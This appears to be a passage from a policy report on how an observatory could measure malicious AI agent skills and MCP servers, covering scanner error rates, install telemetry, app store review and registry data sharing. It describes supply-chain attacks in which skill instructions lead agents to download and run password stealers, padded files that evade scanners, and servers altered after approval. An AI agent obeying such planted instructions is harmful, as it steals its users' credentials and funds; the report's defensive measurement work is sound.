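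Even a better scanner, with skill-vetter's 93.0% sensitivity and 93.7% specificity, would give the registry 303 correct flags and about 4,085 false alarms, so only 7% of the flags would be correct. Specificity would have to reach about 99.5% for half of them to be correct.

Only a large test can show that a scanner's false-alarm rate is this low. In the test by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged none of the 591 harmless skills when they counted only its "malicious" verdicts, but it also caught just 7.4% of the malicious ones. Zero false alarms in 591 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%, which would mean some 330 false alarms across ClawHub, compared with 24 harmful skills found.

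Flags can still save reviewers time. In the first example, harmful skills would be about three times as common among the flagged skills as in the whole registry. But reviewers who looked only at flagged skills would miss the other 127 harmful ones. An observatory that reported the flag rate as the prevalence of harm would claim 19% when the true figure was 0.5%.

### Correcting a flag rate

If an observatory knows a scanner's error rates, it can work back from the flags to the real share of harmful components. The flagged share has two parts, the harmful components that the scanner caught and the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

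flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, the scanner flagged 12,339 of 65,175 skills, or 18.93%. The formula gives (0.1893 + 0.8128 − 1) ÷ (0.6106 + 0.8128 − 1), which is the 0.5% assumed at the start.

With real data, the formula can fail badly. In June, VirusTotal flagged 4,853 of the 61,990 ClawHub skills for which all three scanners had results, or 7.8%. Using the error rates that Xiong and Zhang measured:

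(0.078 + 0.8454 − 1) ÷ (0.2511 + 0.8454 − 1) ≈ −0.79

A prevalence of minus 79% is impossible. With a specificity of 84.54%, VirusTotal should have flagged about 15% of the skills even if all of them were harmless, but it flagged only half that many. Sampling error in the audit doesn't explain the gap, because the estimate is still negative at the top of the researchers' 95% range for specificity. The error rates measured on the 276 skills therefore don't apply to the whole registry. The published rates imply that VirusTotal flagged about 19% of those skills, more than twice the share it flagged on ClawHub, so the sample was clearly not typical.

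The same correction for ClawHub's language-model scanner, which flagged 37% of the skills, gives a prevalence of about 43%. That figure is possible, but there is no good reason to trust it when the same audit produces an impossible one for VirusTotal. If it were right, it would be the share of skills that deserved human review, not the share that were malicious.

Malicious components are so rare that better estimates of error rates would not fully solve the problem. If the estimate of skill-vetter's specificity were wrong by one percentage point, the corrected prevalence would move by more than one point, over twice the 0.5% prevalence in the example. It's safer to have people confirm a random sample of cases.

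### How to publish a prevalence figure

An observatory could use scanners to decide where to look and rely on human reviewers for the count:

1. Define the harm in terms that reviewers can apply, with separate figures for malicious and vulnerable components. State the date of the snapshot and whether the figure counts skills, repositories or publishers. On Skills.sh, at least one scanner had flagged 19% of skills, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill.
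2. Run several scanners and record their versions, models and thresholds. Sort the components into groups by their results, including a group that no scanner flagged and one for components that the scanners couldn't read.
3. Draw a random sample from every group, with larger samples where harm is more likely or the group is large.
4. Have two people judge each sampled component without seeing the scanners' results, and allow them to answer "cannot tell". Run the component in a sandbox if its files don't settle the matter. Publish how often the reviewers agreed.
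5. Multiply the share of harmful components in each sample by the size of its group, add up the results, and publish the total with a range.
6. Group the confirmed cases by the actor behind them, and report the number of actors.
7. At the next snapshot, include some old cases without telling the reviewers, to check whether their standards have changed.

For example, of the 61,990 skills in the June data, at least one scanner had flagged 24,148 and none had flagged the other 37,842. Suppose that reviewers examined 1,000 skills from each group and found 20 malicious ones among the flagged skills and none among the others. The flagged group would then contain about 483 malicious skills (2% of 24,148), with a 95% range of roughly 310 to 740. The unflagged group might contain none, but a clean sample of 1,000 can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, or about 113 skills.

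The observatory could report a best estimate of 0.8%, with a cautious range of 0.5% to 1.4%. The 3,185 listings without a clear result from all three scanners would need a separate sample. If one actor had published half of the confirmed skills, the range should be wider, because 20 skills from a few campaigns provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

This would take 2,000 reviews, each by two people, compared with the 762 that Liu and colleagues carried out. An observatory with less money could review fewer skills and publish a wider uncertainty range.

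## Measuring installation and use: lessons from malware telemetry

Even a perfect count of malicious skills wouldn't show how many people they had harmed. A skill that steals passwords does no damage if nobody installs it but may be an emergency if it is on 300,000 computers. Before a regulator warns about a component or a lab blocks it, they need to know its exposure, meaning how many people or machines it has reached and what it did there.

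### Six measures of exposure

| Measure | What it counts | What makes it too high | What makes it too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Entries in a registry | Copies, abandoned projects | Private and unlisted components |
| Download | Times a computer fetched the files | Automated builds, repeated launches, fake downloads | Caches, company mirrors, remote servers |
| Install | Times someone added it to a host | Reinstallation, sets of components installed together | Copies made by hand, telemetry switched off |
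| Active use | Machines whose host loaded it in a given period | Components that load at start-up but do nothing | Hosts that report nothing |
| Tool call | Requests to run one of its tools | Retries and tests | Skills, which may have no tools of their own |
| Harm | People who lost data, money or something else | Mistaken reports | Victims who never notice |

Most public figures count downloads, which Stein treats as a sign of interest rather than a measure of use. A typical download in his data occurs when a developer adds a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, a simulated computer that people often create for one job and then delete. If a company tests its software on 50 new virtual machines a day and each one downloads a calendar server, the company adds about 1,500 downloads a month, even if none of its staff use the server. Another company might have 2,000 employees who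 use the server daily but add only one download, because they get it from the company's mirror, its own copy of the package index. A cache, which keeps files on a computer after the first download, also hides use.

Remote servers have no downloads to count. Contacting them, as Padilla did, shows which ones are working but not whether any agent uses them.

Install counters seem closer to what a regulator wants, but they depend on hosts or installation programs reporting back. Xiong and Zhang left ClawHub's install counters out of their tests because the underlying telemetry undercounts installs. They used downloads instead, which they described as a measure of attention rather than active use.

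### How many victims are in 1.7 million installs?

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign in which an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a look-alike GitHub account. The copies were harmless when they first appeared on Skills.sh on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that made agents download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. By 2 August, Skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills.

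TechRadar called these "1.7 million downloads" in the headline of *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, although the article explained that they were aggregate installs, not unique users. Zenity Labs itself says the number of victims is unknown.

The total of 1.7 million installs probably counts many people several times. An archived page from 11 July showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for six skills together, almost exactly six times as many. The six must therefore have had nearly equal counts, as they would if most people installed the whole set at once. By August several of the skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, so the total may represent only about 300,000 installations of the set.

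Some of those installs would be repeats by the same person or by automated systems. Others may be fake. The attacker created the look-alike account on 2 July, and three days later one of its skills had 2,264 installs. An attacker has good reason to inflate the count because Skills.sh lists trending skills, and this family reached eighth place. But Zenity Labs reports no evidence of faking, and the skills may simply have benefited from Paperclip's popularity.

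The installs from before 11 July probably matter less. If 7,800 was the running total, it was under 3% of the leading skill's eventual count. But the figure came from a list covering the previous 24 hours, so the running total may have been higher.

Even an install after 11 July didn't necessarily lead to theft. The attacker put the harmful command in a separate set-up file, which the main instructions told the agent to open only when Paperclip needed to be installed or started. Someone who already had Paperclip running might never have triggered it. The counter also missed some people, such as those who got the instructions from a copy in another repository.

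The 1.7 million installs are therefore consistent with a few dozen victims or more than 100,000, and don't prove that there were any. They show that a family of malicious skills stayed prominent on a major registry for three weeks. When the same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This contrast is more useful to a regulator than the install count because it suggests that skill registries lack checks that package indexes already have.

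Zenity (2026) announced its research on malicious skills together with a free service for analysing them, so the company had a commercial reason to publicise a large number. However, its researchers published the main caveats next to that number.

Network records would give a much better estimate. The stolen data went to a known web address, and Zenity Labs advises companies to search their logs for requests to that address. It recommends treating a machine as compromised if the malicious code ran there, and investigating installs where there is no evidence that it ran. If enough companies shared their results, an observatory could report how many machines had sent data to the attacker.

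### How security firms count machines

Antivirus companies have collected this kind of evidence for years through endpoint telemetry, which is data from security software on devices such as laptops and phones. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) describes one large company's Android product. For each installed app, the product sends the company's server a hash of the app, its name, the key its developer signed it with and, if known, the name of the program that installed it. The server returns a reputation score, which helps the product decide whether to warn the user, and the company keeps a record of the lookup. The records the researchers used contained these details but not the apps themselves.

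This lookup happens whether or not anyone suspects the app. If an analyst learns a year later that the app steals passwords, the company can search its old records for the hash and find which devices had the app and when it first appeared on each. A company that stored only its warnings would have no record of the app from the months when it considered the app harmless.

Security firms also share samples of suspicious files, for example through VirusTotal, where Kotzias and colleagues looked up the apps' hashes to label them.

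### Attacks found in old records

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) used stored lookups to find zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before it becomes public. One of its two datasets from the antivirus company Symantec contained 32 billion reports about some 300 million different programs that customers had downloaded onto 11 million computers. The other contained 225 million detections of known malware.

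The researchers started with publicly known vulnerabilities and used Symantec's descriptions to find malware that exploited each one. They took the hashes of the malicious files from the detection data, then used the download reports to find when each hash first appeared on a customer's computer. If that date was before the vulnerability's public disclosure, they had found a zero-day attack.

This method identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for 30 months. Since the records began only in February 2008, some attacks may have started earlier.

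Public vulnerability databases gave the date of the first exploit for only four of the 18 vulnerabilities. All four dates were within a day of disclosure, but the download reports showed attacks at least eight months earlier. Researchers who relied on the public databases would have concluded that the attacks began around the time of disclosure.

The records show that a file was present, but Bilge and Dumitras warn that it may never have run. They therefore interpret the records as evidence of attacks rather than successful infections. Yet they later write that Conficker, a computer worm, had "infected" about 370,000 machines before anyone detected it. Four of their 18 findings also rest on a single computer each, so one mislabelled file could have produced a false discovery.

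The method missed 24 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's analysts had already reported. (The paper gives the analysts' total as 31, though its yearly figures add up to 43.) Most of the missed attacks used malware whose files differed from copy to copy, so the hashes didn't match. Others arrived in documents such as PDFs, but the download reports covered only programs.

Skills are mostly text, so a security product that looks up only programs would have recorded nothing when the malicious Paperclip instructions arrived. A publisher can also change a skill's hash by adding a space. To cover agents, endpoint telemetry will have to include the text files in skill folders, and probably match similar files as well as identical ones.

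### How unwanted apps reached phones

Kotzias and colleagues examined records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. They looked for unwanted apps, which include malware and less serious nuisances such as abusive advertising. Many records showed which program installed an app, so the researchers could compare the different ways apps got onto phones.

| Route | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of the files it delivered |
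|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Play store | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and transfers from old phones | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Bloatware from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google's store was safer than the other large routes, but it delivered two thirds of the unwanted apps because most apps were installed through it. A regulator who concentrated on the riskiest routes would have started with web browsers, which hardly anyone used to install apps. A regulator who examined only app stores would have missed the unwanted apps that people restored from a backup onto a new phone.

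The last column seems to count each different file once, however many phones it reached. By that measure, bloatware (software with an unclear purpose that usually comes with the phone) was twice as risky as Google's store. The columns for installs give a very different answer:

Bloatware: 6.0 ÷ 0.4 = 15

Google's store: 67.5 ÷ 87.2 ≈ 0.77

An app installed by bloatware was about 19 times as likely to be unwanted as one installed from the store, probably because bloatware put a small number of unwanted apps on a great many phones.

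Counting files can also mislead researchers who are comparing threats. Malware made up 40% of the unwanted files, but it reached 11.2% of devices, about the same as the other unwanted apps (11.1%). Necro, the most widespread malware family, reached about 680,000 devices with 985 files, while Smsreg, a less serious family, reached 179,000 devices with about 150,000 files. Most studies of malicious skills count skills, so they could make a campaign with hundreds of unused copies look worse than one popular skill that steals from thousands of people.

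### Who is missing

Both studies cover only customers of one security company who agreed to share their data. These customers may be more careful than other people, and the product may have protected them. Kotzias and colleagues expect that devices without security software have somewhat more unwanted apps. More than half of the devices in their study were in the United States, India and Japan, while China, Indonesia and Nigeria were underrepresented. A sample of 12 million devices has very little random error, but its size doesn't correct for the people it leaves out.

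The results also depend on how apps are labelled as unwanted. If two antivirus engines had to flag an app for it to count, 24.3% of devices had encountered one. If 14 engines had to agree, the figure fell to 10.0%. The researchers chose a threshold of four, which gave 18.3%. They regard this figure as a lower bound because they had VirusTotal reports for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless.

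The records are also limited because the company designed them to protect customers, not to support research. After a file has been found safe, a phone may not look it up again for a long time. As a result, the researchers could fully identify the installing program in only 24% of install events, and this subset may over-represent unwanted apps. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with all 1.7 billion install events.

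Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the records belong to the company. Symantec partly addressed this problem by giving outside researchers access to samples of its data on a shared platform, where it also archived the exact data that Bilge and Dumitras had used. An observatory that relies on private data could do the same with the data behind its published figures.

### What hosts could record

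For agents, the host is the best place to count, because it loads the components and carries out the model's requests. It could save a few facts about each component:

- a hash of the skill folder or local package, or of a remote server's tool definitions
- the registry identifier and version
- how the component arrived, for example from a registry, inside a plugin or with a copied project
- the date the host first loaded it and the days on which it was active
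- how often the agent called each tool or opened each of the skill's files

With these records, investigators could have counted four groups of machines in the Paperclip campaign: those that had the malicious set-up file, those where an agent opened it, those where the command ran, and those that sent data to the attacker. Host records could supply the first three counts, and network logs the fourth. At first, the attacker put identical copies of the file in seven places, so a search for one hash would have found all seven.

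Existing standards provide some of the information a usage log needs. MCP requests name the tool and the calling application. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has a format for recording an agent's tool calls by name. But many servers could have a tool called "send email", so a useful log also needs the component's identifier and hash. Recording names and counts rather than arguments would keep most personal content out of the log, though even a list of someone's components can be revealing.

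### What AI companies already publish

AI companies and platforms have published a good deal about what people use their products for. Stein compares his own download data with several of these studies, including figures from Anthropic, OpenRouter (a service that gives developers access to many companies' models) and Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in agent.

| Source of data | What the share is based on | Share for computer and mathematical work |
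|---|---|---|
| Public MCP tools | Downloads, weighted by number of tools | 92.0% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens, the units of text a model processes | 58.0% |
| Anthropic's service for developers | Usage | 51.7% |
| Anthropic's chat application | Usage | 36.0% |
| Perplexity's Comet | Queries | 30.4% |

The studies classify work differently, so small gaps between them mean little. But the gap between 92% and 30% is large, and it supports Stein's warning that downloads may mostly come from developers. Stein also compared his download data with use counts from Smithery, which include remote servers. He reports that IT tools make up 90% of downloads and 80% of Smithery uses, and concludes that his sample is slightly biased towards developers. However, his detailed results put the Smithery share at 65%, or 75% after weighting by the number of tools, so the bias may be larger than he suggests.

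None of the company figures Stein collected shows how much use involves tools that read, reason or act. According to his summary, Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that most agent activity was in software engineering, with early experiments in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. OpenRouter's data showed that tool calling had risen to about 15% of tokens by late 2025. Perplexity listed the websites Comet visited most, but not what the agent was allowed to do there.

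These figures can help a financial supervisor judge whether agents are spreading into finance, but not whether those agents use a third party's payment server or one built in-house. To show that, the companies would have to publish counts for individual public components, at least the most popular ones.

### Thirteen servers and all the others

A few components account for much of the activity. In Stein's data, 13 servers received 79.3% of all npm downloads of MCP servers, and the top 10% of servers received 93.1%. An observatory could therefore learn a lot about ordinary use from a small panel of users who agree to share their hosts' records.

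Concentration varies between sources, however. On PyPI, the top 13 servers received 42.9% of downloads. For skills on ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% received only 46.93% of downloads, so a panel would have to follow far more skills than npm servers to cover the same share. Use may also be less concentrated than downloads if automated systems keep fetching the same popular servers.

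A small panel will miss most rarely used components. Suppose a panel has 10,000 randomly chosen users. If one user in 1,000 has a particular component, the panel will include about ten of them. If only one in 100,000 has it, there is a 90% chance that the panel won't include any. The panel would need about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Rare components matter because harm can also be rare. Of the 18 zero-day vulnerabilities that Bilge and Dumitras found, eight had affected three or fewer of 11 million computers before disclosure. A random panel of 110,000 of those computers would have had at most a 3% chance of including one affected by any given one of the eight.

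An observatory should therefore use a panel to estimate what agents commonly do, and a different method for suspicious components. Once someone identifies a harmful skill, the observatory could send its hash to every participating host maker and security firm and ask how many machines have had it. This works only if those companies have kept records of components that looked harmless at the time.

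## Reviewing components before and after listing: lessons from app stores

Apple and Google learn about harmful apps from scans, complaints and devices, much as an observatory would learn about harmful components. They can also refuse to publish an app, remove it from their stores and stop phones from opening it. Agent registries have adopted parts of this system, but they usually lack a way to stop installed components from running.

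### From submission to removal

App store review has about eight stages. The figures here are for 2025 unless noted, and come from Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and a similar yearly post by Google.

1. The store checks the developer's identity. Apple refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments.
2. Software analyses the app. Google runs more than 10,000 checks on each one, and Apple's software looks for copied apps and suspicious changes in updates.
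3. Human reviewers decide whether the app follows the store's rules, with the software pointing them to difficult cases.
4. A digital signature on the approved file lets a phone detect whether anyone has altered it.
5. The store lists the app. Apple hid nearly 7,800 deceptive apps from its search results.
6. Users complain about problems, and the store checks published apps again.
7. The store removes apps that break the rules and may close the developer's account. Apple closed about 193,000 accounts.
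8. The phone blocks the app. In a single month in spring 2026, Apple stopped 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps that people had distributed illicitly outside its store.

An update goes through most of these stages again. For agent components the eighth stage is usually missing.

### What the yearly figures leave out

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%), according to the *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Few of these rejections were about safety. Apple cited its safety rules 151,159 times, compared with 1,354,418 times for its performance rules, which cover faults such as crashes. It later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected.

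Google blocked 1.75 million apps for breaking its rules, down from 2.36 million in 2024. According to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*, the company believes its defences are deterring people from submitting bad apps. The count could also have fallen because Google caught a smaller share of the bad apps submitted.

Neither company's count of rejections includes the harmful apps it accepted, so the counts don't show what share of harmful apps the reviews caught. Google's published figure is 1.75 million rejections. If that was 99% of the apps that broke its rules, about 18,000 got through. If it was 90%, about 194,000 did.

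Apple gives one figure for apps that passed review and later turned out to be harmful. It removed nearly 59,000 apps that developers had changed to commit fraud after Apple approved them as something ordinary, such as a puzzle or a calculator. This counts only the apps Apple found. Apple doesn't say how long they were available or how many people had downloaded them, so the removals could reflect quick detection or months of theft.

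Removals are also hard to compare between years. Apple removed 82,509 apps in 2024, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, and 166,899 in 2025. But 72,271 of the 2025 removals came from a clean-up of outdated apps. Without them the 2025 total is 94,628, though the 2024 figure may include some clean-up removals too.

Kotzias and colleagues' study of 12 million Android phones is better evidence of what a store misses, because they counted unwanted apps that had reached users. A store could produce similar evidence by asking a second team to review a random sample of the apps it had accepted.

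### Approval followed by a change on the server

Amazon lets outside developers add voice apps to its assistant, Alexa. It calls them skills, but they work more like remote MCP servers than like folders of instructions. Amazon turns the user's speech into a structured request and sends it to the developer's server, which returns the answer.

In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different Alexa skills from stores in seven countries, then submitted skills of their own to test Amazon's review. Amazon checked a skill's description, sample phrases, basic functions and server security. It reviewed the skill again if the developer later changed the phrases or settings, but not if the developer changed the code on the server.

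The researchers submitted a trip planner with an unused type of request that could receive a phone number. After Amazon approved the skill, they changed the server's code so that the skill asked users for their number, supposedly to text them the itinerary. Alexa has a permission system for phone numbers, but the skill avoided it by asking aloud. (The researchers collected no data from users.)

Amazon's identity check also failed to stop the researchers from publishing skills under the names Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, though a reviewer stopped one under the name Philips. The researchers think the results differed because different employees reviewed the skills manually.

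These tests show that someone could have misled users this way, but they don't show that many people did. Amazon also retests skills for some weeks after publication, but *Alexa, is the skill always safe?* (Le, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that Amazon took about a week to remove some altered test skills and never caught others. When a registry approves a remote component, it has checked only how the component behaved during the test.

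### How four agent registries review components

Li and colleagues note that the major community marketplaces for skills, unlike the old ChatGPT plugin store, require no security review before publication. Current registry policies range from almost no review to review close to an app store's.

| | Official MCP Registry | ClawHub | OpenAI's plugin directory | Anthropic's connector directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
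| Who can submit | Anyone who controls the name they publish under | Anyone with an account in good standing | People and businesses with a verified identity | Anyone on a paid Claude plan |
| Checks on submission | Ownership of the name, format of the entry | Automated audit | Automated scans, with test cases for a review team | Review for safety, security and compatibility |
| Checks after listing | Reports from the community | User reports, holds on suspicious listings | Daily scans of tool definitions, user reports | Ongoing reviews |

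The official registry's maintainers rely largely on package indexes and other registries to scan code. Model Context Protocol tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. A regulator shouldn't take a listing there as a sign that anyone has examined the server.

ClawHub combines three outside scanners with its own language-model review, ClawScan. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says each skill receives a status, which indicates how users should react, and a separate risk level, which describes how much power the skill has. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account might get "Review" and "Medium" without being malicious. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files because one of its scanners can't read them, which is a sensible rule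 for anything a scanner can't examine. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* allows ClawHub to hide a listing while staff investigate, and allows publishers to appeal a ban.

OpenAI asks publishers for much more. According to its *Upload and submit your plugin*, a publisher whose plugin includes a remote MCP server must prove control of the server's domain and provide a test account. The publisher also supplies five tasks the plugin should complete and three requests it should not carry out. For a notes plugin, one of those three requests might be to transfer $100.

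After publication, OpenAI scans the server's tool definitions every day. If a publisher changes a tool's description, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. But OpenAI keeps no copy of the tool's code, which runs on the publisher's server, and OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* states that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them. Alexa's review had the same gap. OpenAI could narrow it by repeating the publisher's test cases without warning, since it already asks publishers to keep the test account working.

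Anthropic reviews components before and after listing them. Its directory includes "verified" and "community" connectors, but it warns that verification "isn't a security audit". It no longer accepts skills or local servers on their own, so publishers have to put them inside a plugin.

### ClawHub after the first attacks

Early in 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, reports that 335 of them appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube utilities. Their instructions told users to install a "prerequisite" that led to a password-stealing program.

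ClawHub responded by adding VirusTotal and ClawScan and blocking downloads of skills they flagged as malicious. The registry was growing fast. By 18 March, Hu, Shang and Zhang had collected 26,502 skills for *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026), over nine times as many as Koi had audited. ClawHub had labelled more than 30% of the skills they collected as suspicious or malicious.

Some attacks still got through. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* describes five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May:

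- Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for financial traders, and delivered a password stealer. They used the same "prerequisite" trick as ClawHavoc, but ClawHub's audit passed one and had no verdict on the other.
- One hid a password stealer in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, more than many scanners will read.
- One gave financial advice but sent users to products that paid its publisher a commission.
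- One had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to buy a token, after the publisher had bought it at the lowest price.

The financial adviser skill fetched its list of products from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice without updating the skill. The researchers changed their Alexa trip planner in much the same way.

ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June it announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, whose scanner now examines every skill.

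Koi found 341 malicious skills by auditing the whole registry, while Unit 42 chose five to describe and doesn't say how many skills it examined. The lower number therefore isn't evidence that ClawHub had fewer malicious skills by then. Unit 42 also belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such skills, including a product from Koi. The five cases do show that ClawHub's new checks missed a trick that had already appeared in hundreds of skills.

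### How many reviewers would ClawHub need?

A person who read the TradingView skills would probably have noticed that they sent users to an unrelated website for instructions. Whether ClawHub could afford to have people read every skill depends on how many arrive. Between the March and June snapshots by Xiong and Zhang, the registry grew by 31,776 listings in 91 days. If each review took 15 minutes:

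31,776 ÷ 91 ≈ 349 listings a day

349 × 15 minutes ≈ 87 hours of review a day

87 ÷ 8 ≈ 11 reviewers

ClawHub would need 11 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, or about 16 working five-day weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness.

The number of people needed also varied widely around the average. A team of eleven would have fallen behind in the spring. In March, when publishers added about 850 skills a day, the work would have taken 27 people a day. Between late June and mid-July, six or seven could have kept up.

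Updates would add more work. Apple received about 4.2 submissions in 2025 for every app in its store, counting new apps, updates and repeated attempts. At that rate, the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June would lead to about 750 submissions a day, enough to occupy 23 reviewers. This is only a rough estimate, because developers may update skills more often or less often than apps.

ClawHub could reduce the work by having people review only the skills its scanners flag. Its language-model scanner flagged 37% of skills in June. At that rate, about 129 of 349 new listings would need review, which four reviewers could handle in a day. Adding a small random sample of unflagged skills would give reviewers some chance of finding cases like the TradingView assistant that passed the audit.

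A large company can afford a staff of 16 to 40, but that is much harder for a community project such as the official MCP Registry, whose maintainers say they have limited capacity to moderate.

### Who should hold the gate

The best reason to have a gatekeeper is that it can act on what it learns. An outside researcher who finds a malicious skill has to report it and wait, while a registry can delete the skill, close the account and check the publisher's other work. A gatekeeper also sees the components it rejected, which never appear in a public snapshot. One campaign was responsible for 335 of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found, so a registry that recognised the actor behind it early could have prevented nearly all of them. The registry would need a good identity check, because a banned publisher can open another account.

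But no single reviewer controls what gets listed across open registries. A publisher banned from ClawHub can still get the same skill listed on Skills.sh, so when one registry removes a skill, the others have to remove it too. A host could prevent this by loading only reviewed components, as iPhones long accepted apps only from Apple's store, but users would then depend on the host's maker for everything their agents can do.

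The company that runs a store may favour its own products. Lentzsch and colleagues note that when a user's words match several Alexa skills, Amazon favours the ones it made. Labs could do the same with their own calendar or search tools. Anthropic promises no fees, no preferred connectors and one review process for everyone, but it reserves the right to remove any listing at any time and for any reason. OpenAI reserves a similar right, and it chooses which plugins to promote. Outsiders cannot easily check how either company uses this power without records of its decisions.

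Governments can also use a store's control over what it lists. Apple removed 2,045 apps from national stores in 2025 because governments demanded it, and 1,213 of those demands came from Russia. A country that required all agent components to pass through one registry would also make them easier to censor.

Strict review therefore makes most sense in the labs' own directories, because a lab controls the host and can stop it from calling a component. Open registries can more realistically rely on automated checks, quick removal and some human review of random samples. In both cases, someone other than the operator should measure how well the review works.

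### Records an observatory should ask for

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Submissions, with new components and updates counted separately | Whether a rise in rejections only reflects more submissions |
| Rejections and removals, with the rule broken | How many concerned harm rather than poor quality |
| Hashes of rejected versions | Whether a rejected component appeared in another registry |
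| Who or what made each decision | Which problems software misses and people catch |
| Dates of submission, listing, first warning and removal | How long users could install a harmful component |
| Installs before removal | How many users it may have reached |
| Appeals and reversals | How often the registry wrongly removed something |
| Decisions about the registry's own components | Whether it applies the same rules to itself |

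Apple already publishes some of these records. In 2025 developers appealed against 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the appealed removals involved fraud or illegality. The low rate could mean that Apple rarely makes mistakes or that it rarely corrects them. An observatory would have to examine a sample of the cases to find out.

Dates are the most useful addition, because an observatory can use them to measure how quickly a registry acts. Companies can publish such figures. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which EU law requires, shows that Apple took an average of 3.96 days to process 48 complaints from developers. No comparable figure exists for how long harmful apps remain available. On ClawHub, the skill with the padded file was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had exposed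 it in March. An observatory should ask for the median delay and the slowest cases, since an average can hide a skill that stayed up for two months.

Much of this information already exists. OpenAI emails publishers the reasons for a rejection, so it could publish totals without collecting anything new. ClawHub's ClawScan includes the registry's scanning recipe, so an observatory can run it on saved copies of skills and compare the results with the published verdicts.

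None of these records would reveal harmful components that nobody has noticed. To find them, an observatory's own reviewers would have to sample accepted components, so the observatory should also ask for test accounts on remote servers.

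## Getting companies to share what they see

An observatory can't get most records of use and harm without help from the hosts, labs, registries and security firms that hold them, and these companies have sensible reasons to refuse.

### Why companies hold back

This information is part of what security firms sell. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), a non-profit through which security firms exchange data. He told SC Media that these firms used to compete by claiming to know something their rivals didn't. Use counts are also valuable to hosts, because they show which third-party tools would be worth copying.

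Some records would embarrass the companies that publish them. For example, a registry that published the dates of its first warning about a tool and of the tool's removal would show how long it had left users exposed. Venčkauskas, Jusas and colleagues (2024) report that organisations hesitate to share security information because they might expose private data and lose market value.

A company can also get into legal trouble by accusing the wrong publisher. Scanners wrongly flag many publishers, including the makers of ClawCall. At a 2025 congressional hearing covered by Cybersecurity Dive, a technology trade group warned that suppliers might sue companies that raised suspicions about them.

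Contracts are another obstacle. A lab may have promised a bank to keep its tool calls confidential, and even a count of the bank's payment calls could break that promise. Privacy law also makes companies selective about whom they share with. Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2025) interviewed 15 security professionals for *Share and benefit* and found that organisations prefer to share with recipients they know, partly to comply with European data protection rules.

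Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Two hosts that compare the hashes of password stealers are unlikely to worry a competition authority. If they exchange monthly sales figures or agree to block the same publisher, a rival could accuse them of collusion. They would be safer sending use counts separately to an observatory that publishes only totals.

Sharing also takes staff time. Daniel (2025) argues in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that companies need a business reason to do the work and that appeals to the common good are not enough.

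### What five registries gain by pooling

Suppose that five registries list the same harmful skill, and each has a 30% chance of catching it, independently of the others. If they tell each other what they find, the skill escapes only when all five miss it:

chance that all five miss it = 0.7^5 ≈ 17%

chance that at least one catches it = 1 − 0.17 = 83%

Pooling raises detection from 30% to 83% without anyone buying a better scanner. The gain is smaller if the registries use similar methods. Suppose that half of all harmful skills use a known trick, which each registry catches 60% of the time, and that no registry can detect the other half. Each registry still catches 30% overall, but pooling now gives:

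0.5 × (1 − 0.4^5) ≈ 49%

If all five ran the same scanner with the same settings and always got the same verdicts, pooling would add nothing.

It's hard to know where real registries fall in this range. The five scanners on Skills.sh rarely agreed, but this is weak evidence that their methods complement each other. Most of their flags were probably false alarms, and scanners can disagree about harmless skills while missing the same harmful ones. The registries could find out by planting the same known malicious skills in a closed test and comparing which ones each registry caught.

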